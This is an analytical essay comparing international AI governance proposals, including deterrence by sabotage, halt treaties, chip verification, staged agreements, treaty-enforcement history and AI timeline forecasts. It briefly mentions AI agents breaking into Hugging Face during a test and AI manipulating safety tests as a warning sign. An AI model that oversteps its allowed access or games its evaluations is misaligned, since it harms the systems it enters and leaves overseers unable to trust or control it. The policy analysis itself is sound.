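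Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They argue that a state that disables a project in advance does not need weapons that survive an attack, that the fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, and that MAD worked although its assumptions never fully held. They are right that some of the comparisons are irrelevant, but prevention needs better information than retaliation does. Retaliation responds to an attack, whereas a country that sabotages an AI project has to predict what the project will become. It may have to act before it is certain, because waiting could leave it too late to stop the project, and it may then start a war over a harmless data centre.

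The case for MAIM also depends on whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Delaney similarly suggests that dozens of warheads might survive an attempt to disable an arsenal. If they are right, the leading country could not simply dominate its nuclear-armed rivals, and those rivals would have less reason to risk a war to stop it.

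### Sabotage, resilience or restraint

Work published in 2026 mostly looks for ways to make sabotage less tempting. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. The possibility of powerful new weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared dangers, such as misuse and AI that does not follow human goals. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will make sabotage unnecessary, but in Root's basic game both countries carry it out.

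Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind, and spread out and protect its data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, along with defences against military uses of AI. This is close to the opposite of MAIM, which asks states to leave their projects vulnerable.

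The disagreement is largely about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no country gains complete control at any single moment. If that is right, well-protected data centres make everyone safer, but if one country can leap ahead in a few months, they protect the project its rivals most fear. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before counts somewhat against Mazarr's forecast, though a doubled pace is still far from a sudden leap.

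Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could show it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. For example, it could make public promises or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide its models' behaviour. They concede that a promise made today may mean little once the United States is far stronger, and that its leaders and their aims will change. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia would take any comfort from American assurances.

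But a promise can help without being fully convincing. Suppose, as before, that China would attack if it saw more than a 20% chance of domination. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States will gain the power to dominate it, and a 60% chance that the United States would use that power, the chance of domination is 24%. A promise that lowers the second figure to 45% brings the chance of domination down to 18%, below the threshold.

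### Dangers that sabotage would not stop

MAIM is mainly meant to deter one country from getting far ahead of the others. In an online reply to Wildeford and Delaney, a defender of the plan explained that the gap between rivals matters more than how capable either one's AI is. If the United States and China advanced side by side, neither would have much reason to attack, yet either could still lose control of its AI. A red line at fully automated research would cover part of this danger, because people would have little oversight of that research. It would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because they were taking a test.

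Abecassis would therefore draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Rivals could see such a line more easily, and it would hold both countries back even if neither was ahead. But it would delay some of the benefits of AI. Abecassis later helped write the MIRI halt treaty, in which a limit on training compute replaces the vague line around automated research.

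A balance between states does little to protect their citizens. A government could use AI far below the red line to watch and control its own people without giving a foreign rival any reason to intervene. Countries that lack the means to sabotage a major project would also have little say over where the red line is set.

The threat of sabotage also wouldn't deter a terrorist group, which has no large data centre to lose and may be impossible to find. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang leave this danger to nonproliferation, the part of their strategy meant to keep advanced chips and dangerous models from rogue actors. Deterrence and nonproliferation can conflict, because a laboratory that lets in a foreign intelligence service may also be easier for thieves to enter.

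## What the proposals share and where they differ

The table compares the nine proposals on the five questions from the start and adds the main risk each one targets. Two of the proposals, compute verification and research limits, would be parts of a larger treaty.

| Proposal | Main risk | Who must join | What it limits | How others see a breach | What follows | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
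| Voluntary standards | Loss of control, misuse | Willing governments and companies | Nothing binding | Companies' reports, outside tests | Embarrassment | Companies |
| US–China incident channel | Conflict | United States and China | Nothing | Each side reports its own incidents | Nothing agreed | Each government |
| Compute verification | Loss of control | Countries with many AI chips | Whatever the treaty sets | Chip logs, sensors, inspectors, informants | Left to the treaty | Whoever makes and runs the equipment |
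| Inspection agency with chip controls | Misuse and loss of control outside the leading countries | Chip suppliers, then their customers | Unlicensed large training runs | Audits and inspections | Loss of chips and markets | Chip suppliers, above all the United States |
| Conditional treaty | Loss of control | At least the United States and China | Models that fail safety tests | Tests and audits | A compulsory pause | Safety institutes and their governments |
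| Halt treaty | Loss of control | United States and China, then nearly everyone | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspections, chip tracking, spying | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack | United States and China |
| Research limits | Loss of control | The same countries as the halt | Better training methods and chips | Interviews, whistleblowers, checks on AI agents | Prosecution at home, the halt's penalties abroad | Officials who classify research |
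| Single project | Loss of control through racing | Depends on the design; some leave out China | Large training runs outside the project | Any large outside run is a breach | Loss of chips or cloud services | The project's leading members |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Domination by one country | Nobody has to sign | A dash for superintelligence | Spying | Sabotage, then open attack | States able to sabotage |

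The more demanding plans include many of the same tools. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals, including the MIRI draft. Seven call for inspections inside data centres, and seven include a register of where chips are. Fewer would restrict supply, with three calling for export controls on AI chips and two for a cap on chip production. The proposals differ more on what to forbid and who decides.

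### Broad but shallow, or deep but narrow

In September 2026 the United States and China both signed the G20 ministers' statement and agreed to set up their incident channel. Neither agreement limits what anyone can build. The conditional treaty and the halt would limit much of it, but neither government supports them. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* attributes this to self-interest, because weak outside rules help both countries protect their market position. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain's guardrails need both countries to take part. If so, each can demand weaker guardrails as a condition of joining.

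Economists and political scientists have found a similar pattern in older treaties. No court or police force can make a country keep its promises, so each member must find it worthwhile to stay in. Barrett (1994) modelled environmental agreements under this condition and found that they can do little when many countries share the resource. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises the prediction that agreements will be "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow".

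Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. They were answering scholars who had noticed that countries keep most treaties even though violators rarely face punishment. They argue that countries may keep their treaties because they sign easy ones, just as a school orchestra that rehearses less can still make few mistakes if it chooses easier music.

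The main example is a pair of countries that each charge tariffs of 100% and promise to cut them. If one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a while. Two periods of this punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of ending the treaty for good cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

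The threat of retaliation may not deter a country from cheating on an AI agreement, because the country could win before the retaliation hurts it. Suppose the race game repeats every year, and each year's payoff counts for 95% as much as the one before. Permanent mutual restraint is then worth 60 in total. A country that cheats for a year and then faces an endless race gets only 23, so the threat of retaliation should deter it. But if cheating lets it win for good, it gets 80. Cheating is therefore the better choice if the country thinks a year's head start has more than about a 65% chance of bringing permanent victory, even if its rivals would retaliate forever.

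*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and change their behaviour substantially. Making a treaty better at one of these often makes it worse at another. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon their land absorbs before they would ratify it. The protocol gained members but lost some of its effect. Canada's emissions were still about 30% above its target in 2005.

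Other researchers doubt that the trade-off is so strong. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is There a 'Depth versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, studied more than 200 global environmental treaties since 1950. Treaties with specific obligations had slightly fewer members, but the difference could easily be chance. Monitoring and enforcement clauses made no significant difference to membership, while offers of assistance clearly attracted members. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, uses a bargaining model to show that for many problems the trade-off disappears if members can adopt different levels of a policy.

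These findings support offering chips or shared benefits to countries that join. But Bernauer and colleagues could study only treaties that governments had finished negotiating, and the most demanding proposals may never get that far. Setting different obligations for different countries also suits some AI rules better than others. Brazil could have lighter reporting duties than the United States without much harm, but China and the United States could hardly accept different limits on training, because the one with the higher limit would pull ahead.

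Few countries can reach the frontier of AI, which gives it one advantage over climate change. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that small groups cooperate more easily, partly because neighbours deal with one another often and can reward or punish each other. A deep agreement between two governments may therefore be possible even if one among 190 is not. But algorithmic progress will gradually let more countries develop what the two have forbidden, making the problem more like climate change.

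### When a great power breaks the rules

None of the nine proposals has a dependable response to a violation by the United States or China. Embarrassment is a weak penalty, and a chip ban would hurt China for a few years but would barely hurt the United States. The halt treaty and deterrence by sabotage both end in attacks on a country with nuclear weapons.

The great powers cheated on earlier limits too. Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons despite a limit of 33,000. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged them from responding to those they knew about or suspected.

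Great powers sometimes back down when threatened with retaliation. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs just before the European tariffs were due to start. Barrett considers this a good model of enforcement because the threat was credible and would have harmed only the violator. But the steel tariffs were worth far less to the United States than leadership in AI, and the dispute took more than a year and a half.

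The broadest evidence on enforcement comes from a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine their results. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier puts the number of treaties analysed at 53.

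The team converted the results to a common scale and compared six fields. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction, and some may have done harm. Outside trade and finance, the team also examined complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement.

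This is discouraging for the Manchester Compact and the incident channel, which rely on openness, but it does not prove that adding penalties would make an AI treaty work. Governments choose which treaties to enforce, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. The sample was also tiny compared with the total of more than 250,000 treaties, and an average for a whole field can hide a treaty that worked.

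Two of the team's other findings matter for AI. Treaties did better when fewer countries negotiated them, perhaps because large groups weaken the text to reach consensus. The measured effects were also larger at signing than at later legal stages. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. This favours starting talks even if they produce only a modest text, but is less encouraging for a halt that must last for decades.

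### A ban without inspectors and a ban that worked

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but provides no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After joining the convention, the Soviet Union expanded a secret weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

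Large AI projects are easier to detect than biological ones. A vaccine factory can also grow anthrax, whereas frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. That advantage will shrink as smaller sites become sufficient for training. States also have a stronger incentive to pursue AI. The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because its nuclear arsenal made them seem unnecessary, but it regards AI as vital to its economy and military.

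The Soviet case is also a warning against relying on whistleblowers. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, yet about fifteen years passed before one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected and described it. If each worker had independently had even a small chance of reporting it, someone would almost certainly have done so much sooner, but fear and loyalty can silence a whole workforce at once.

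The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has been far more successful. It has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. Barrett gives much of the credit to its design. Members agreed not to trade with non-members in the banned chemicals or in products containing them, and this threat worked so well that they never had to carry it out. Poorer countries got easier limits at first but had to reach the same final target, and by July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to help them. The companies that made the old chemicals were also the best placed to sell substitutes.

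In 1996, however, Downs and colleagues considered the protocol shallow because most of the cuts in emissions came before countries had ratified it. They quote Barrett's 1994 view that it may not have achieved much more than countries would have done anyway. By 2008, Barrett thought the protocol itself had made a huge difference. Both views may be partly right. Members had adjusted or amended the protocol seven times by 1998, so it may have started shallow and become deeper.

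A chip agreement would copy the ban on trade with outsiders, and access to chips or models could take the place of the fund. But AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell, unless narrow systems prove nearly as profitable as general ones. The trade ban would also be harder to apply to products. The protocol's negotiators wanted to ban goods made using the chemicals, even if they contained none, but experts decided this was not feasible. Software that an illegal model helped to write would pose the same problem.

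A ban on superintelligence can also tolerate less cheating than the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. A single secret project could defeat it, whereas the ozone layer can recover even if a few factories cheat.

### The cost of stronger penalties

Governments could also misuse any penalty strong enough to stop a determined country. A government that can cut off a rival's chip supply over a forbidden training run could do the same in a trade dispute, and one that is allowed to attack data centres could do so on mistaken evidence.

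Outsiders may also reject the authority of those who impose the penalties. Barrett recalls that when Britain held a debate on climate change in the UN Security Council, many countries without a seat were angry. They wanted the issue to stay in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. A halt run by the United States and China would give such countries more reason to object. The PNAS finding about small groups adds to the difficulty, because a treaty between two countries may work better than one among 190 but represents far fewer people.

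Enforcement does not always need a powerful central body. Members of the WTO and the Montreal Protocol impose trade penalties themselves, and Downs and colleagues suspect that such decentralised schemes are the most effective. The trade bans that Trager and colleagues propose would work in a similar way. These bans would be suitable when a country fails an audit and has a year to improve. A hidden training run that will finish in days requires an almost immediate response, and few governments have the spies and weapons for that. Enforcement therefore requires much more concentrated power when violations are fast.

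### Solving one risk and leaving another

Five of the nine proposals mainly target loss of control, and two more target it together with misuse. The incident channel mainly targets conflict, and deterrence by sabotage is meant to stop one country from dominating the rest. No proposal is mainly meant to stop a leader or a small group from using AI to seize power within a country, although Forethought's joint project includes some safeguards against a takeover.

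An agreement can greatly reduce the risk it targets and still leave a lot of danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% from loss of control, 4% from misuse and 2% from war. A halt might cut the risk from loss of control to 2%, leave misuse at 4% because people can still download existing models, and raise the risk from war to 5% because members may attack violators. The simple sum of these risks would fall from 16% to 11%, a large improvement, but misuse and war would account for 9 of the remaining 11 percentage points.

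Governments that rank the risks differently may disagree about a treaty even if they agree about how it would work. A country that fears terrorists with biological weapons may care most about open models. One that fears American domination may prefer deterrence to a joint project under American control, even if the project has better safety procedures.

### Design flaws and conflicts of interest

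A proposal can fall short because it is badly designed, because countries' interests conflict, or because nobody yet knows how to solve a problem. If the United States and China both sincerely wanted an agreement to succeed, a veto that protects one country from inspection would matter much less, but undefined terms and unsolved problems would still cause trouble.

| Weakness | Main cause | What could mend it |
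|---|---|---|
| Nobody has defined an incident that requires a call | Design | An agreed list and a deadline |
| The conditional treaty does not settle what happens after an unclear test | Design | A rule on who must prove what |
| The halt treaty does little about AI agents that do research | Design | Limits on how people run models |
| Nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe | Missing knowledge | Safety research |
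| Inspectors may miss small hidden sites | Missing knowledge and conflicting interests | Better detection, and less reason to hide |
| The United States and China can block action against themselves | Conflicting interests | Both would have to fear the race more than the loss of a veto |
| The United States rejects global rules | Conflicting interests | A change in what its leaders want or believe |

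Experts disagree about how many of these problems stem from conflicting interests. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues place in a "managerial" school, argued that countries seldom set out to break treaties. They blamed violations on vague wording, limited capacity and social or economic changes that governments could not control. They proposed clearer procedures, technical and financial help, and openness. If they are right, better drafting could achieve much more than the table suggests. Downs and colleagues reply that confusion does not explain why countries built warships in secret.

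For AI, each school is probably right about different countries. A small country may fail to regulate its data centres because it has too few experts, and assistance would help. A leading country that hides a training run is probably breaking the rules deliberately.

A related dispute is whether the leading countries' interests conflict as much as their governments think. If the race is a trust dilemma, as *The Manhattan Trap* and *Against racing to AGI* argue, governments only need better evidence about their existing interests. Shared safety tests could then help a great deal, but they will change little if leaders understand the danger and still prefer to race.

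A scientific panel could help settle this, but perhaps not quickly. *International AI Institutions* mentions the objection that nearly two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Researchers who study digital technology also have more trouble getting data than climate scientists, because companies hold much of it.

Experts are similarly divided on verification. Baker and colleagues see the weaknesses of chip monitoring largely as engineering problems, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to eventually become intractable. If Koopmanschap and Barten are right, an agreement with a low enough limit would eventually depend on governments not wanting to cheat, however good the inspectors' equipment was.

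## Combining the proposals in stages

A plan that lacks inspectors or penalties could borrow them from another plan. In the race game, the expected penalty for racing must exceed 1 to deter a country. Suppose losing access to chips would lower an importing country's payoff by 3 points, but its rivals have only a 20% chance of catching a violation. The expected penalty is 0.6, which is too low. If good inspections raise the chance to 90%, the expected penalty rises to 2.7. Inspections alone carry no penalty, so deterring this country would take both measures.

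However, combining proposals can't supply something that all of them lack. Adding inspectors to a chip ban, for example, would not make the ban hurt a country that makes its own chips. The better hope for the United States and China is that a series of small agreements persuades each that the other will hold back too, which would be enough if the two countries are in a trust dilemma.

### Six stages from a declaration to superintelligence

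Scher and colleagues describe one such series in an appendix to their halt treaty.

1. **Declaration.** The American and Chinese leaders rule out certain uses of AI, and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification. This stage needs only willing leaders.
2. **Disclosure.** Officials get secure lines to one another. Each year the two governments confidentially describe their most consequential AI systems, including what they can do and where the data centres are, but not their weights or algorithms. They also give notice of large training runs. They need the chip tracking from stage one, because a government cannot declare chips it has not counted.
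3. **Negotiation and trials.** The two governments negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to check how chips are used. The tests need stage two's declarations to check and stage one's research to have produced working equipment.
4. **The full agreement.** The halt takes effect, using methods that the trials have shown to work.
5. **Research.** Countries use the time to work on AI safety, misuse, economic disruption and the concentration of power. This stage lasts only as long as the limits hold.
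6. **Superintelligence.** Developers build it, using the solutions from stage five.

Scher and colleagues call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". The stages have no dates, and governments are already taking them out of order. The incident channel of September 2026 belongs to stage two, but the two presidents have not made stage one's promise about cyberattacks.

The third stage is also much harder than the first two. The first two require information, while the third requires two rivals to settle nearly every hard question in the halt treaty at once. The earlier stages would give the negotiators better facts and some practice dealing with each other, but a government could complete both and still refuse any limit.

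The plan is more specific about what happens after the agreement takes effect. Governments would register the largest groups of chips first, on a schedule based closely on how quickly each group could exceed the training limit.

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registration | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
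| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

These times assume that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, which is optimistic, so most violators would need longer. But a cluster of 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in under three hours, so inspectors would have to be at the very largest sites before the agreement began. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to track clusters above 1,000 chips in advance.

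### From incident reports to a limit on training

A shorter sequence shows more clearly what each government would risk. Suppose the United States and China begin with incident reports and shared tests, then exchange registers of their chips, then admit each other's inspectors, and finally limit training.

Incident reports cause each side some embarrassment, and either can stop sending them. They also let each government measure the other's honesty. If American intelligence already knows of five serious Chinese incidents and Beijing reports four of them, Washington has some evidence of Beijing's honesty before it relies on a Chinese list of data centres.

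The chip register is harder to reverse. Once a rival knows where a data centre is, the owner can regain secrecy only by building another one elsewhere, and Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned time for a gigawatt-scale site. If a government later expels inspectors, they will still remember the building's layout, power supply and security.

Inspectors can start before the register is complete. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they could begin counting chips and setting up cameras immediately if governments let them into the data centres. The largest sites are visible from space, so the two countries could inspect those while compiling the rest of the register.

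A limit on training would erase the United States' lead over China, which Finke puts at around seven months, because China could keep advancing until it reached the same limit. The United States could leave the agreement afterwards, but it would not regain that lead.

The two countries would therefore probably reach their points of no return at different steps. China, whose data centres are less well known, gives up the most when it hands over the register, while the United States does so at the final step. China might reasonably fear that the United States would obtain the register and then refuse to accept the limit.

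One remedy is for the two countries to exchange the registers in ten batches, so that if one quits, the other has revealed at most one batch more than it received. Another is for both countries to accept a high limit, such as 10²⁷ FLOP, on the day they exchange the first batch. The limit would bind American companies sooner than Chinese ones, and the two governments could lower it as inspections proved reliable.

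### Combinations that work against each other

A joint project needs scientists from several countries to share their methods, while non-proliferation is meant to stop those methods from spreading. The MIRI plan includes some of both. In its second stage, countries pool resources so that they don't all need their own projects, but the final agreement bans publishing or teaching better training methods.

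The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a rival plan from a group that forecasts AI progress, calls for openness. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each country can then see what the others are doing, which makes a secret breakthrough less likely. But anyone with hidden chips could also use any published breakthrough. Openness could work if many developers advance together under inspection, but combining it with MIRI's low limit on training would teach people how to get around the limit.

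Offering chips to countries that join, as the halt treaty would, gives inspectors more sites to watch. If 20 countries each received 10,000 chips, the world's stock would grow by only about 1%, but each of the 20 new sites could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within days. Members could instead rent computing power in data centres that inspectors already monitor, which would be much easier to police, but a country might not value access that the host could cut off in a dispute.

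The worst conflict is between inspection and sabotage. A register of each data centre's location and capacity is also a list of targets, and the halt treaty allows members to attack forbidden projects. A government that expects an attack therefore has reason to leave sites off the register. Deterrence by sabotage depends on rivals being able to find and hit data centres, and *AI 2040* even recommends "mutually assured compute destruction". A more complete register could make a first strike more damaging.

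Cryptography could reduce this risk. Each government could hand over a hash of every entry in its register, with a secret random number mixed in so that nobody could guess the contents. Inspectors would pick some hashes, and the owner would reveal only those entries. The rival could then check, without seeing the whole list, that nobody had changed it since the exchange. This would not reveal a site that the owner had never listed, and hashing would do little to hide a large data centre, since satellites can find it.

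### How long treaties take

Verified arms control is rare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements in more than 50 years, and only two other major arms control agreements with such requirements since the Second World War. The table shows how long some well-known treaties took from the first serious talks to entry into force, and when an AI treaty would take effect if it took as long.

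| Treaty | Talks began | Took effect | Time | If AI talks began in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | April 1997 | 17 years | Early 2044 |
| START | June 1982 | December 1994 | 12½ years | Mid-2039 |
| 1963 test ban | October 1958 | October 1963 | 5 years | Early 2032 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | March 1970 | 4½ years | Mid-2031 |
| New START | May 2009 | February 2011 | 21 months | October 2028 |
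| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | July 1986 | October 1986 | 3 months | April 2027 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The final talks on the test ban opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and produced a text in ten days, and the treaty was in force less than three months after the talks began. The negotiators moved fast because they left out underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on how many inspections a ban on those would need, but each could detect most other tests from a distance.

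New START was quick partly because its negotiators could reuse definitions and inspection methods from START. The convention on nuclear accidents followed the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, and its drafters could draw on guidelines that the IAEA had issued the year before. It also required little more than prompt warnings.

A limit on only the largest AI training runs could follow the example of the test ban, because satellites can find the sites where they take place. A low limit would depend on finding small hidden clusters, so it looks more like the ban on underground tests that the negotiators left out.

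Ratification can add years as well. START took effect more than three years after the American and Soviet presidents signed it, and the Soviet Union broke up in the meantime. Governments could agree to apply an AI treaty provisionally from the day they sign, as the first members of the GATT trade agreement did in 1948.

### How long there may be

Forecasters disagree about whether even the faster treaties would be fast enough. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

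The forecasters' biggest piece of evidence is METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing. From it, they calculate that AI is already speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. Their simpler methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They warn that their hurried analysis may contain errors, and since one estimate moved the forecast this far, the next could move it back.

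In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the November forecast, puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep making itself much more capable with a fixed supply of chips, and Erdil thinks the evidence that it could is weak.

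On Erdil's numbers, a treaty negotiated as fast as New START would have at least an 80% chance of taking effect before the explosion, but on Kokotajlo's it would probably come too late. A treaty as slow as START would take effect in mid-2039, only just before Erdil's median date. Even Erdil's later forecast therefore gives little reason to delay talks. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but Patel reports that both Erdil and Kokotajlo accept that the world needs a workable plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if that plan includes a global treaty.

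These forecasts have already made one staged plan out of date. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) describes a scenario in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted, and a deal in 2029 comes just in time. Four months after it was published, several of the same people expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027, two years before the deal.

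### An agreement kept ready

Governments could draft a treaty now and agree that it will take effect when a particular event occurs. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), a nuclear policy analyst draws on the history of arms control to recommend doing the technical work even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. The technical work includes definitions, which are tedious but critical. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents shows the value of such preparation, although governments can agree on a warning system much more easily than on a limit.

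Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries should negotiate when to slow AI development rather than how fast it should proceed. Both governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If these signs showed that danger was growing faster than safeguards, the governments would slow or stop specified kinds of development.

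Governments may disagree about whether the event has happened. Suppose the trigger were AI progress at twice its historical pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about 2 times, but METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Governments therefore could not tell from the best available measurement whether the trigger had been reached, and China could not check the redacted evidence behind METR's estimate.

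Conditions for ending a halt raise a similar problem, and Finke adds that governments may weigh risks differently from the experts they appoint. Governments can also disagree about an event long after it happens. The United Nations still does not recognise as legitimate the withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty that North Korea announced in 2003. A jump in computing power is the easiest of Wagman's warning signs to see from abroad, but a new training method could bring the same danger without such a jump.

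Who can activate the trigger matters as much as how it is worded. Suppose two governments each have an independent 60% chance of recognising a real danger and a 10% chance a year of raising a false alarm. If both must agree, they will act on 36% of real dangers, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year. If either can act alone, they will act on 84% of real dangers, but the yearly chance of a false alarm rises to 19%.

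A pause may also have to begin before the technology to monitor it is ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, points out that a pause on training today would probably mean switching data centres off. Better tools would let them restart for permitted work. The limit would therefore come before most of the verification, which reverses the usual sequence. People would lose the AI services those data centres provide, but inspectors can check that a site is off much more easily than they can check that it is doing only permitted work. Waiting for better tools is also risky, because verification may become harder or even impossible as AI grows more capable, as *Article VII*, part of the commentary on the book's draft treaty, warns.

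Either government could therefore be allowed to start a 30-day pause at the largest sites. The pause would end after 30 days unless both agreed to extend it. If both governments had prepared, that would be long enough to register every cluster above 1,000 chips on MIRI's schedule. A false alarm would be costly but bearable. Even if China secretly kept working throughout the pause, the United States would lose only about one month of its seven-month lead.
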